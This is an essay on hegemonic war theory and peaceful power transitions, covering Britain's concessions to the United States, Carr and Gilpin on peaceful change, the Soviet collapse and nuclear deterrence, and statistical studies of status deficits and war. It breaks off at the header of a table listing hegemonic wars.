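During the war with Spain in 1898, an American battleship took more than two months to sail from the Pacific coast round South America to join the fighting off Cuba. Afterwards the United States wanted a canal under its own control. Pauncefote and the new secretary of state, John Hay, agreed in 1900 that the Americans could build and run one but not fortify it. The Senate insisted on a right of defence, and Britain refused. In November 1901, with its army tied down in South Africa, Britain signed a second version that replaced the treaty of 1850 and left out the ban on fortification.

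Britain had given up an equal say over the route between the oceans. In return, it got a guarantee that ships of all nations would use the canal on equal terms, which was valuable to Britain because it had the world's largest merchant fleet. In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal shipping from the tolls. Britain protested that this broke the treaty, and in 1914 President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption, shortly before the canal opened. Britain could not have forced him to do so. One dispute about tolls is weak evidence of American restraint, but a government that sees a stronger partner keep an inconvenient promise has some reason to risk relying on that partner again.

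The Alaska dispute went worse for the British side. The United States had bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, and an 1825 treaty had defined its border only vaguely. After prospectors found gold in the Yukon in the 1890s, Canada wanted a harbour on the inlets that led there. In 1903 Britain and the United States agreed to submit the dispute to six "impartial jurists", three from each side. President Theodore Roosevelt chose his secretary of war, a senator who had already declared the Canadian claim baseless, and a former senator from Washington state. He had also moved troops to southern Alaska and let British ministers know that if the tribunal failed he would draw the line himself.

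Britain appointed two Canadians and its lord chief justice, Lord Alverstone, to the Alaska boundary tribunal, and Alverstone voted with the Americans. The United States kept an unbroken strip of coast, while Canada received two small islands. The two Canadian members refused to sign the award. Britain ended a quarrel and gained some goodwill in Washington, mostly at Canada's expense, and a declining power concedes more easily when someone else bears the loss.

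### From supremacy to parity

From 1904 Admiral John Fisher brought British warships home. He cut back the dockyards at Halifax, Jamaica and Esquimalt, and by 1906 the last British garrisons had left Canada. Britain withdrew without a treaty or any promise from the United States, and gained only the use of the ships and crews elsewhere.

Britain's official measure of naval rank changed just as quietly. The government still claimed to keep a fleet equal to the next two combined, but the Admiralty had begun to leave the American navy out of the count. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, had written privately in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford a fleet as large as Britain's, and then a larger one. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg found in *The Weary Titan* (1988) that British officials gave up worldwide naval supremacy without quite admitting it to the public,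 or perhaps to themselves.

Britain had to admit the change of rank in 1922. Congress had approved a building programme in 1916 that would have given the United States a more modern battle fleet than Britain's within a few years. Britain also came out of the First World War owing the American government more than four billion dollars. At the Washington conference the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap thirty capital ships, half of them unfinished, if others made cuts too. The treaty that followed allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each. Britain also let its alliance with Japan lapse because the Americans disliked it.

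In exchange, Britain avoided a naval race it would probably have lost. Britain was the declining power, with a quarter of American industrial potential, so parity was a generous rank for it. The settlement left out cruisers, which Britain needed to protect its trade routes, and talks about them broke down in 1927. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told his colleagues that everyone knew war with the United States was not unthinkable. The two governments settled the cruiser question in 1930.

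### Carr and the uses of a threat

Carr's *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) contains the best-known theory of how such adjustments work. Carr distinguished disputes about what a state's existing rights are from disputes in which one side wants to change those rights. He thought disputes of the second kind caused most wars and revolutions, and that no court could settle them, because they depend on the parties' relative power, which a court has to ignore. The Alaska tribunal supports his view because it was a court only in form.

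The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, writing in the same years, wanted states to accept a legal duty to obey changes decreed by a competent international body. Carr replied that this would require a world state. He looked to the history of employers and trade unions. Workers won the right to strike, then extracted concessions by striking or threatening to strike. After enough of these contests, both sides came to prefer conciliation and arbitration, though the unions kept the right to strike. Carr hoped that dissatisfied states might follow the same course, with threats of force at first and fewer later. He admitted that only experience could show whether this was utopian.

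Carr therefore treats threats as a normal part of peaceful change. A union leader or a head of government acts for other people, and can justify a large sacrifice to them only by pleading that he had no choice. Carr's clearest example is Lithuania, which closed its border with Poland after the Poles annexed Vilna in 1920. The closure probably did Lithuania little good, but no Lithuanian politician could risk ending it. When Poland mobilised an army and sent an ultimatum in March 1938, Lithuania reopened the border at once, to general relief.

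Gilpin reduces the theory to two conditions. The challenger must be able to put pressure on the dominant states, which otherwise have no incentive to concede. And the dominant states, because they benefit most from the existing order, have a moral obligation to make the greater concessions. In Carr's view, appeasement of Germany failed because the concessions came too late. While Germany was disarmed and its demands were moderate, it could not pressure Britain and France. Once it could, they offered concessions that no longer satisfied it and that looked like weakness, so it asked for more. Carr was slow to recognize how badly this had gone. In the first edition he described the negotiations before the Munich agreement as the nearest recent approach to peaceful change on a major issue. He cut the passage from the second.

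Theorists today know peaceful change mainly through Carr and Gilpin. Kristensen's *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations* (2019) recovers a wider interwar debate, in which others put their hopes in legal institutions or a sense of community among nations.

The Anglo-American case meets both of Carr's conditions. Cleveland and Roosevelt applied pressure, and Britain made most of the concessions. But Germany before 1914 could apply pressure too, and by Crowe's account Britain had met nearly every German demand for twenty years. Carr's conditions may be necessary for peaceful change, but they do not explain why British concessions led to friendship with the United States and war with Germany.

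### Why Britain gave way to this rival

Schake argues that the two countries avoided war because they came to resemble each other. Britain extended the vote to most men, while the United States conquered a continent and then took colonies overseas, and each began to see the other as more like itself than any third country. The political scientist Charles Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), also gives weight to a common culture, compatible social orders and constitutional restraints on both governments. But he argues that diplomacy came first. Britain made a concession when it had too many enemies, and the Americans responded with restraint. Business ties and talk of Anglo-Saxon kinship turned the truce into a friendlier relationship only after that.

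Kupchan's order fits the dates better than an explanation based on kinship alone. Britain and the United States shared a language when they went to war in 1812 and when they nearly did in 1895. Many Irish Americans, who shared most of the same culture, detested Britain and campaigned against the arbitration treaty. Britain also reached agreements in these years with Japan and tsarist Russia, which it hardly resembled, so likeness can't have been necessary for concessions. It may have mattered more for what Britain feared would follow them, since British politicians could imagine living under rules made in Washington more easily than under ones made in Berlin.

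Distance is a simpler explanation. An American fleet in the Caribbean could threaten British trade and colonies, but a German fleet in the North Sea could threaten Britain itself. Britain would also have had great difficulty defending Canada in a war. Distance also helps to explain why Britain did not attack while its navy was still far stronger. In the earlier example of preventive war, fighting at once fixed the odds permanently. But in 1896 Britain could only have bombarded American ports. It could not have occupied the country or stopped its growth, so it would have faced the same problem ten years later with an angrier opponent. Its last good chance to stop that growth was probably in 1862, when the cabinet considered offering mediation, which would have helped the Confederacy break up the United States, but decided against it.

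Gilpin's explanation, that Britain settled its other disputes to face Germany, fits the later steps better than the first. Britain gave way over Venezuela before Germany had passed its first navy law, and Bönker found that France and Russia remained Britain's main worry until well after 1906. A general shortage of ships and allies is enough to explain British policy up to then. By 1922 Germany had no battle fleet left to fear, and Britain accepted naval parity with the United States because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans.

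Britain had looked for alternatives to retrenchment. Gilpin mentions a scheme to pool the resources of the empire, especially the self-governing colonies, in a "Greater Britain", which attracted too little support at home or abroad. Reformers also wanted to revive British industry, but Gilpin agrees with the economist W. Arthur Lewis that social, political and ideological obstacles ruled out every means of faster growth. Some critics later complained that Britain had retrenched too little and should have left India as well. The officials Friedberg describes dealt with one overstretched department at a time rather than choosing among grand strategies. The Treasury's reluctance to pay for ships was partly responsible for a policy that looks far-sighted in retrospect.

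### Did Britain concede its dominance?

Gilpin knew this case well, yet he wrote that no leading state seemed ever to have avoided a war by "willingly conceding dominance" to its challenger. His argument depends on a distinction that he words inconsistently. Early in the 1981 book, he treats a change of leading state as a change *within* a system, because the members are still states of the same kind. A change *of* the system replaces the members themselves, as when nation-states replaced the medieval order in Europe. Much later, he writes that peaceful change is most feasible within a system and hardest when the system itself is at stake, but there the harder kind evidently includes a new state taking the lead.

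On the later usage, Britain's concessions before 1914 were changes within the system. Britain gave up primacy in one region to protect its position everywhere else. Gilpin compares this with the American response in the 1970s, when oil-producing countries took control of the world petroleum market from Western companies. The United States accepted an enormous loss of wealth partly because two of the leading producers, Iran and Saudi Arabia, were its allies and did not challenge its position.

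The treaty of 1922 went further, since it concerned rank at sea throughout the world, but it made the United States an equal rather than a leader. Britain still had its empire and the strongest voice in the League of Nations. It lost the lead during the Second World War. In 1940 it granted the United States 99-year leases on bases from Newfoundland to British Guiana, those in Newfoundland and Bermuda as a gift and the rest in exchange for fifty old destroyers. In 1944 it accepted a monetary system built around the dollar. It did these things to survive a war with Germany and then to pay for the peace, not to avoid a war with the United States. Nelson, in *Bow to the Hegemon*, an interview with Schake, also places the end of the transition in 1945. The transition was peaceful between the two countries, but calling it peaceful is rather misleading about a period that included a world war.

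The British case therefore does not refute Gilpin's claim, though partly because of how he worded it. If Carr was right that states make large concessions only under pressure, no dominant power will ever concede its position "willingly", and the claim cannot be refuted. Without that word, the claim would be easier to test. The British case would count against it in one region but be inconclusive for the world as a whole, because nobody can say whether Britain would have given up the rest of its position peacefully without the two German wars, or whether the Americans, who had turned down leadership in 1920, would have accepted it.

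## The Soviet collapse, and whether nuclear weapons ended hegemonic war

In the epilogue to his 1981 book, Gilpin compared the United States with Britain before the First World War. America had led the system since 1945 but could no longer afford to, and it had the "classic symptoms of a declining power": rampant inflation, chronic balance-of-payments trouble and high taxes. It was also retrenching, as Britain had. It had left Southeast Asia, formally recognised the Soviet sphere in eastern Europe and accepted Soviet nuclear parity. The Soviet Union was "the rising challenger" and the only state that seemed able to take America's place.

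Ten years later the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Gilpin had seen some of its weaknesses. He wrote that its growth and technology were sluggish, that its neighbours were industrialising, and that its non-Russian peoples might demand more autonomy. He thought the coming decades might be harder for it than for the United States. He warned that such pressures could provoke "powerful defensive reactions" from its rulers, but they mostly did not.

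He did not predict war either. The superpowers' allies were too weak to drag them into one, and America's main economic competitors were its friends, so economic and military quarrels did not reinforce each other. He also thought ideology had helped keep the peace. Each government believed history was on its side, so neither had felt the panic that came before earlier great wars. He worried most that one of them would lose this confidence. Soviet leaders did lose it in the 1980s, and they retreated.

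### How large was the Soviet economy?

Official Soviet statistics exaggerated output, so Western analysts had to rework them. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, cite a CIA estimate that the Soviet economy peaked in 1970 at 57 per cent of American gross national product. Many economists, including some at the CIA, thought this far too high. The textbook chapter *The Cold War and Its Aftermath* puts the Soviet economy of the 1980s at only one-sixth the size of America's, and the Soviet defence budget at two-thirds. If both figures are right, defence took four times as large a share of the Soviet economy as of the American one.

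Brooks and Wohlforth put military spending in the early 1980s at 15–20 per cent of Soviet output and roughly 40 per cent of the state budget. Allies added to the expense, because East European countries took Soviet energy and raw materials and sent back goods that few other customers would have bought. The CIA estimated that the cost of the Soviet Union's global position more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. Gilpin expected the dominant power's commitments to outgrow its income, but in the Cold War this problem was worse for the challenger.

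Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain lagged Germany by less, 0.8 points a year, in the two decades before 1913, and Brooks and Wohlforth think this was enough to change British grand strategy. The technological gap was wider. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American ones made almost 8.7 million. Soviet officers feared the microelectronics in the next generation of American weapons.

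### Retreat without a war

Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet government withdrew its army from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and lost control of its own republics. Wohlforth describes a withdrawal "from the Elbe to the Eurasian steppe" with hardly a shot fired. This is true of relations between the superpowers, though Soviet troops killed civilians inside the Soviet Union, in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius.

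A war would not have solved the problems behind the retreat. In the earlier example of preventive war, the dominant power attacks because it still has an even chance of winning everything. The Soviet Union had no such chance in 1985, because the world's most advanced economies were allied against it. Even a successful invasion of West Germany would have wrecked the kind of industry the Soviet Union lacked.

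Nuclear weapons also made retreat safer. Brooks and Wohlforth leave them out of their main explanation because the nuclear situation changed little in these years, but note that the weapons gave Moscow a margin of safety. A government with thousands of warheads could give up its buffer states without expecting anyone to invade.

The United States had little reason to attack an opponent that was already withdrawing. According to Larson's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, Joshua Shifrinson argues in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* that a state gaining on a rival may even help that rival if doing so serves its own strategy. American policy was friendly in tone but firm on German membership of NATO, which mattered most for the balance of power in Europe.

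### How much was Gorbachev's choice?

Wohlforth reports that most scholars thought realism, Gilpin's tradition, which explains world politics mainly by power, failed to account for these events. Many of them explained the events by ideas instead. Some argue that a crisis discredited the old policies and that Soviet specialists, often in touch with Western colleagues, had new ones ready. Others think that leaders learned from failure, or that Gorbachev's circle came to want to belong to the West rather than oppose it. On all these accounts, economic decline left Moscow with several options, and another leader might have tightened discipline at home and held on for years.

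Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the new ideas were largely a product of the decline. Records of the Politburo, the party's top committee, show that its members worried about the decline repeatedly from 1980 onwards. Gorbachev's predecessors had already capped the growth of military spending. In 1980–81 they ruled out invading Poland to suppress the trade union Solidarity, although Soviet troops had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

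They also examined Soviet hard-liners, who faced the economic pressure but disliked Gorbachev's ideas. If these men also saw the problem, new thinking could not be the whole explanation. Some did, including Valery Boldin, who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991 and acknowledged that the United States had gone through a real technological revolution. But this evidence also supports the view that ideas mattered. In the early 1980s, senior officers who worried about the same lag wanted a crash programme in microelectronics, on the scale of the nuclear effort of the 1950s. They agreed that the country was falling behind but concluded that it should compete harder.

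Timing is another difficulty. Brooks and Wohlforth date the Soviet leadership's real alarm to the early 1980s, a claim Trachtenberg examines in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. Growth had been slowing for twenty years by then. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that nobody can recognise a trend until it has lasted some time, and that the decline steepened in the mid-1970s. That is reasonable, but their explanation is hard to test because it doesn't specify how long the delay can be.

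Wohlforth also developed the case for material decline with the political scientist Randall Schweller. Elsewhere Wohlforth argues that appeasing the stronger superpower was Moscow's best response to decline, though he doesn't call it the only one. *No one loves a realist explanation* (Wohlforth 2011) revisits his main arguments using newer evidence. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Decline explains why some Soviet leader would have had to cut commitments, but it explains much less well why Gorbachev refused to use force in eastern Europe in 1989, or why he gave up East Germany within a year in return for German money and few firm guarantees.

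### A challenger that falls back

In Gilpin's usual account, a state's power outgrows its prestige, but the Soviet Union had the opposite problem. By the 1970s it had the standing of America's equal in arms treaties and summit meetings, though its economy was at most half the size of America's. Gilpin suggested a possible explanation in 1981, when he wrote that nuclear weapons largely determined a state's place in the hierarchy of prestige, which weakened the old link between prestige and industry.

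Parts of the theory fit the collapse well. The Soviet Union's international position came to cost more than its economy could support, and retreating lost Moscow its allies, a risk Gilpin had warned about. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in eastern Europe, and by July 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The new ranking of states, with the United States alone at the top, matched the distribution of economic and conventional military power much better than the old one.

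The theory explains less well how this came about. Its cycle has no place for a declining challenger, so that case needs a different explanation, in which the challenger fears decline but cannot remedy it by fighting. Such an explanation could be built from his five assumptions, but he did not build it. *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014) treats his link between capabilities and a stable order as conditional, and on that reading a single peaceful case is only weak evidence against it.

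The Soviet collapse is also a poor guide to other transitions. Fortmann and Haglund's *Of ghosts and other spectres* uses the Cold War's ending to cast doubt on the idea that cycles of great-power war must continue, and the case does show that a large shift in rank can happen without such a war. But the weaker state stepped down and the leading state kept first place, so we don't know whether the United States would have made way for a stronger Soviet Union.

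The collapse also probably did not close the gap between power and prestige for good. Russia inherited a nuclear arsenal that rivals America's and a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, along with a much smaller economy. Its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that its government did not accept its reduced rank.

### No prize worth a nuclear war

A more general objection is that nuclear weapons have made hegemonic war pointless. Gilpin quotes its best-known version, from the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau in 1961. Morgenthau said that before nuclear weapons, a statesman who chose war was like a sensible gambler. He risked part of his country's people and wealth, and could bear the loss if he lost. In an all-out nuclear war he would lose everything, whatever the prize. Hegemonic wars are the most likely to become nuclear because states fight them with nearly unlimited means.

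In the four-period example from earlier, attacking at once was worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 to the dominant power. If the war cost it 3 instead of 0.1, attacking at once would be worth 2 − 3 = −1. The dominant power would do better to give the rising power every benefit in every period, which would leave it with 0. The rising power would have no reason to attack either, since even after its chance of winning rose to 0.8, a war over the last three periods would be worth 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 to it.

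In Gilpin's terms, no state can then expect the benefits of changing the system by war to exceed the costs, however wide the gap between power and prestige becomes. Hegemonic war, which he thought had reordered every earlier system, would no longer reorder the system.

### Gilpin's reply

In his 1988 essay, Gilpin accepted much of this. He doubted that a war between nuclear powers could stay limited, or that either side could find the result acceptable. But he denied that this made hegemonic war impossible, because he thought governments rarely start such wars knowingly. The governments of 1914 probably would not have gone to war if they had known what it would be like. Wars with results that no government would knowingly accept are therefore less new than Morgenthau's argument suggests.

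This is a good point, but it proves less than Gilpin wanted. Many people in 1914 could hope for a short war, but leaders of nuclear states know the worst outcome in advance, which gives them a reason to avoid the small wars that might lead to it. American and Soviet armies never openly fought each other in more than forty years of rivalry.

Accidents remain possible, however. A government that would never choose nuclear war may still accept a one per cent risk of it to win a dispute, and its opponent may do the same. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered using a nuclear torpedo when he was out of contact with Moscow and American ships were dropping practice depth charges. In 1988 Gilpin also imagined a desperate state, perhaps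 "a declining superpower", turning to nuclear blackmail. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later without attempting it.

Gilpin also argued that nuclear peace depends on "deliberate policies" and is not permanent. Each superpower feared that the other would find a technology that let it escape retaliation. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down incoming missiles that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. A working shield would have let the United States strike without expecting to be destroyed in return. In the example above, that would lower its cost of war from 3 and make fighting a rational choice again. The programme never produced such a shield, but Gilpin asked how else one could explain the hopes and fears it raised.

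Recent events support him on the policies. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding successor, according to *Managed Stability to Competitive Deterrence*. MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* recounts that Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban in 2023 and that President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume. Jiang (2026) judges in *What is nuclear order?* that the Cold War nuclear order is over and that nothing has yet replaced it. But deterrence needs each side to have weapons that would survive a first strike, and both sides still had those weapons after the treaty expired. A breakthrough that could find or stop them would be far more serious than the loss of the treaty.

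### Was great-power war dying anyway?

The American political scientist John Mueller thought that both sides of this debate gave nuclear weapons too much credit. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he argued that war between developed countries was disappearing as duelling and slavery had, after people who once considered them natural came to find them repulsive and absurd. He thought that the First World War had begun this change in Europe, and that the Second would not have happened there without Hitler. In his view, industrial war was terrible enough, even without nuclear weapons, to deter anyone satisfied with what they had. He wrote elsewhere that a fall from the fiftieth floor is worse than one from the fifth, but that few people who enjoy life want to try either.

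On this view, the Cold War still carried a risk of major war. Katz, in *The Decline Of Soviet Power*, quotes Mueller's prediction that "one of the few remaining potential causes of major war" would disappear if the Soviet Union began to behave like an ordinary great power.

If deterrence keeps the peace, a technology that defeats deterrence could bring hegemonic war back, but if Mueller is right, even a government with a perfect missile shield would not want such a war. The peace since 1945 cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict it. E-International Relations' *Realism and Peaceful Change* points to a large fall in wars between states since 1946, which is encouraging but mostly concerns smaller wars. Hegemonic wars have always been rare. Gilpin's 1981 list has a gap of a century between Napoleon's defeat and 1914, and his 1988 list has a gap of 144 years between 1648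 and 1792, both longer than the 81 years of the present peace.

### What is left if war is blocked

The gap between power and prestige may stay open. Great wars used to destroy old institutions and produce a winning coalition that built new ones, as when the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) expect existing institutions to survive because nobody has the interest or the capacity to close them. The Security Council still gives permanent seats to the five main victors of 1945. India has the world's largest population and a nuclear arsenal, but no permanent seat.

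Rivalry can also continue without a great war. Gilpin warned in 1981 that the more governments reduce the risk of total nuclear war, the safer it becomes to fight limited wars. A rising power might take small pieces of territory one at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war, until the dominant power had lost its position. Deterrence would then be restraining the dominant power more than the challenger. The methods that He and colleagues describe are more varied and include sanctions, export controls, disinformation, sabotage and proxy wars. They compare the result to a tug-of-war rather than a gladiator fight, which leaves one clear winner.

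The remaining possibility is peaceful revision, but on Carr's account that depends on pressure, and the strongest pressure was the threat of war. Gilpin, following Henry Kissinger, wrote that diplomats used to compromise because they expected deadlock to end in battle. If they no longer expect that, they can leave a dispute unresolved for decades. Concessions may also strengthen the challenger and invite further demands, an old problem that *Russia in Global Affairs* calls "death on the installment plan". Nuclear weapons make concessions less dangerous, since a state that can destroy any invader can safely lose some influence, but they also make concessions less necessary.

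He and colleagues, including the political scientist T. V. Paul, are more hopeful. They argue that the next change in the distribution of power may be more peaceful than earlier ones because nuclear deterrence means no state can gain from a great war, conventional weapons now favour defence, and smaller states are reluctant to join rigid alliances. They think the most realistic peaceful outcome is coexistence, in which states respect one another's territory and stay out of one another's internal affairs while their relative power changes. They see more ambitious arrangements, such as shifting groups of great and regional powers that manage particular problems together, as less likely.

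Their main precedent is the end of the Cold War, but it supports their case less than it seems to, because the leading state gave up nothing. Their argument from deterrence is stronger, though they admit that it cannot rule out accidental or limited wars, and that new doctrines for limited nuclear use may weaken it. In a passage on AI, they also allow that a breakthrough giving one power a foolproof offensive weapon could undermine their whole argument, but they consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread quickly.

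## Does the gap predict war across many cases?

The histories so far suggest how a gap between power and prestige can lead to war, but a few famous cases can't show how often it does. Political scientists have therefore tried to measure the gap for nearly every state since 1816 and check whether the states with the largest gaps fight more. They use the term "status inconsistency" for the difference between a state's rank in capabilities and its rank in recognition.

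### Measuring power and recognition

Most of these studies measure power with data from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer started at the University of Michigan in 1963. Its Composite Index of National Capability averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. *Reconsidering Power in International Relations* (Akgül and Renda, 2020) used the index to compare 20 countries between 1991 and 2012. The index doesn't directly measure technology, which Gilpin counted as part of power, so countries with many people and a lot of heavy industry score highly. China has ranked above the United States on it since the 1990s.

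Researchers usually measure recognition by counting the diplomatic missions a state receives. Few governments can afford an embassy in every capital, so where they open embassies partly reflects which countries they think matter. The count would be useless if every state sent a mission to every other, but *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads* argues that most people greatly overestimate how many diplomats states exchange.

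A plain count of diplomatic missions gives one from Togo the same weight as one from the United States. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, avoided this by using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Every state starts with the same score and divides it equally among the states to which it sends missions. Each state's new score is roughly the sum of what it receives, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. A mission from a highly ranked state therefore counts for more. Renshon compared each state's rank in recognition with its rank in capabilities, and called a shortfall in recognition a status deficit.

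In 1817, for example, Britain ranked first on the capability index, with about a third of the total for all states. It ranked fifth in recognition in Renshon's data, according to Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019) in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable-10-23*, a set of reviews of his later book. Britain's status deficit was therefore 5 − 1 = 4 places.

This result is strange because Britain had just helped to defeat Napoleon. One of the reviewers, Robert Trager, quotes an Austrian official at the Congress of Vienna who thought Britain "could have imposed her will upon Europe". Bavaria ranks first in the 1817 data, though it barely took part in the Congress. This is probably because many small German states had missions in one another's capitals, and under PageRank a state that sends only two missions gives half its score to each host. Trager suggests taking states' power into account when weighting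 their missions, but that would put power into the measure of recognition and artificially shrink the gap between the two.

Voting rights offer another way to measure a gap. Schweller (2015), in *Rising Powers and Revisionism in Emerging International Orders*, notes that China had 3.66 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, fewer than Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together, while producing about 8 per cent of the world's output, a gap of about 4.3 percentage points. At market exchange rates, China's share of output was nearer 13 per cent, which would make the gap about twice as wide. A reform that the United States had delayed for years then raised China's share of the votes to about 6 per cent in 2016. Voting shares measure a state's part in running the order rather than its prestige, but their meaning is clear.

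### What an embassy does not show

An embassy is poor evidence of prestige in Gilpin's sense, which is a reputation for power. A government may open one for trade or information without fearing its host. Communist China received few missions in the 1950s because many governments recognised its rival in Taiwan. Yet its army had just fought the Americans to a stalemate in Korea, and few doubted that it was willing to fight. A count of missions gives China a large status deficit in those years, although its reputation for power was high.

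In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define reputation as a belief about a state's traits or likely behaviour, based on its past actions, and status as the state's position in a ranking that others accept and defer to. They expect reputation and status to change together where institutions are weak and to diverge where institutions are strong. A permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, for example, does not depend on how its holder performed in its last war.

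Marina Duque, in *Recognizing International Status*, finds that self-reinforcing dynamics and social closure, rather than the attributes of states directly, determine who receives embassies. Choi (2021), in *Where you sit matters*, finds that governments also take cues from one another when deciding whether to cut ties. A measure of prestige based on embassies will therefore lag behind changes in power, as Gilpin expected prestige to do, but it will also show gaps between power and prestige that are unrelated to anyone's estimate of a country's strength.

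Researchers disagree about whether embassies measure prestige or power. Akgül and Renda treat diplomatic representation as both a sign and a source of national power, and recommend adding it to the capability figures. A study of status inconsistency that did this would include embassies in both the power and prestige scores, then subtract one score from the other.

### Sixty years of mixed results

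The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung proposed the underlying hypothesis in 1964, in *A Structural Theory of Aggression*. He argued that aggression is most likely from people, groups or nations that rank high in one respect and low in another. Their high rank gives them resources and a sense that they deserve better than their low rank brings them. He added that they would seldom turn to extreme violence unless they had tried other ways of rising and their culture had some practice in violence.

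Michael Wallace tested the idea in a 1971 article and a 1973 book, *War and Rank Among Nations*. He added up the mismatches of all the states in the system at five-year intervals between 1820 and 1964 and compared the totals with the amount of war that followed. Higher totals were followed by more war, usually a decade or more later. In the book he traced a path from mismatch to alliances, then to arms build-ups, and then to war.

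James Lee Ray (1974) looked instead at individual European states between 1816 and 1970, and found little sign that those with a mismatch fought more. Both results can be true, because Wallace had only about thirty observations and the two world wars account for a very large share of the fighting he counted. Anything that was high before 1914 and 1939 would therefore have correlated with war. His totals also cannot show whether the states with mismatches were the ones that fought.

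Later work did not settle the matter. Volgy and Mayhall, in *Status inconsistency and international war* (1995), divided the years from 1950 to 1987 into two periods and found a link between status inconsistency and the frequency of wars only in the later one. They concluded that status inconsistency matters only under certain conditions in the international system. They may be right, but dividing 38 years into two periods leaves very few wars in each.

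Renshon revived the subject with better methods and much more data. He found that states with status deficits start more wars and more militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. His doctoral dissertation, *Fighting for Status* (2012), had described under-recognised states as "overwhelmingly more likely" to start disputes at almost every level of intensity. He also found that a deficit matters more among a state's own peers than in the world as a whole, and that starting a conflict raises a state's recognition over the next five and ten years.

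Some details fit hegemonic war theory badly. Gilpin thought that states gain prestige by using power successfully, but Levy and colleagues report that starting a conflict raised a state's recognition almost as much as starting and winning one. Under-recognised states also tended to target weaker states of about their own standing, whereas in Gilpin's theory the challenger takes on the leading state.

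The larger difficulty is that the best statistical evidence that the gap matters comes from small states after 1918, while the theory is about great powers, mostly before then. The effect is stronger for small states than for major powers, and a deficit measured against their own peers had no visible effect on whether major powers started disputes. There is also no effect before the First World War, although all three of the modern hegemonic wars on Gilpin's 1988 list began in 1914 or earlier. The data start too late to cover the first two, but they include the decades before 1914, when German leaders talked constantly about rank.

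Renshon replied that the weaker effect for major powers matches his experiments. He had political and military leaders play a game in which putting in more money never brought a gain. Those he had prompted to think about threats to their status put in more, but the prompt had little effect on participants who felt powerful. This is a reasonable defence of his own theory, but it further weakens Gilpin's, in which the most powerful states are the ones that fight over rank.

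There is also a problem in the arithmetic. Suppose that a state's risk of fighting depends on its power *P*, its recognition *S* and the gap between them, with weights *a*, *b* and *c*:

risk = *aP* + *bS* + *c*(*P* − *S*) = (*a* + *c*)*P* + (*b* − *c*)*S*

The data can determine only the combined weights *a* + *c* and *b* − *c*. Suppose risk rises by 3 for each unit of power and falls by 1 for each unit of recognition. This fits both a model in which the gap matters (*a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 1) and one in which it doesn't (*a* = 3, *b* = −1, *c* = 0), and the two models predict the same wars. The sociologist Hubert Blalock raised this problem in the 1960s about studies of status inconsistency among individuals, and it applies equally to states. Trager makes the related objection that if a state's power grows while its embassies stay the same, its measured deficit grows too, so it is hard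 to tell whether the deficit or the growth leads to conflict.

Simple separate effects of power and recognition cannot make a gap in both directions dangerous, so one way to distinguish the gap's effect from theirs is to assume that pattern, as Powell's model does. But then a state with more recognition than its power justifies should also be dangerous, and Renshon's theory covers only states with less recognition than their power justifies.

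The newest study, a 2026 article by Choi, examines declining status rather than the gap. Choi writes that scholars have reached no clear consensus on status and conflict, partly because they have looked almost exclusively at mismatches. She measures how far a state is embedded in several overlapping diplomatic communities, which Renshon's method could not do because it put each state in only one. Over nearly 200 years, states that were losing their place in these communities were significantly more likely to start militarised disputes.

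This result is hard to reconcile with others, including her own. Choi's dissertation found that brokers, states that link others lacking direct ties, started more disputes between 1817 and 2001, and that brokerage had nearly twice the effect of military capability. If under-recognition causes conflict, a well-connected state should be less likely to start a fight than an equally strong one with fewer connections. A broker is not quite the same as a highly ranked state, which may explain the difference, but the choice of network measure clearly matters a great deal.

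Other recent evidence also points to decline as a cause of war. *War and Peace* (2025) reports an experiment in which players chose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. They fought most when economic prospects were getting worse and least when they were improving. The players risked only money, but the pattern fits preventive war better than war started by a resentful rising power. Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status in the International Relations*, finds that mismatches between states' attributes and their recognition generally shrank between 1960 and 2015. Wars between states became rarer over roughly the same period, as the theory would predict, but so many other things changed that this is weak evidence for it.

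### Which wars count

None of these studies tests hegemonic war directly, because there have been too few such wars for statistics. Scholars do not agree on which they were, either. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a chapter by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, sets out five "global wars" that George Modelski identified in a theory of world leadership. Levy proposed a list of his own in his 1985 essay on general war:

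| Wars | Gilpin, 1981 | Gilpin, 1988 | Modelski | Levy |
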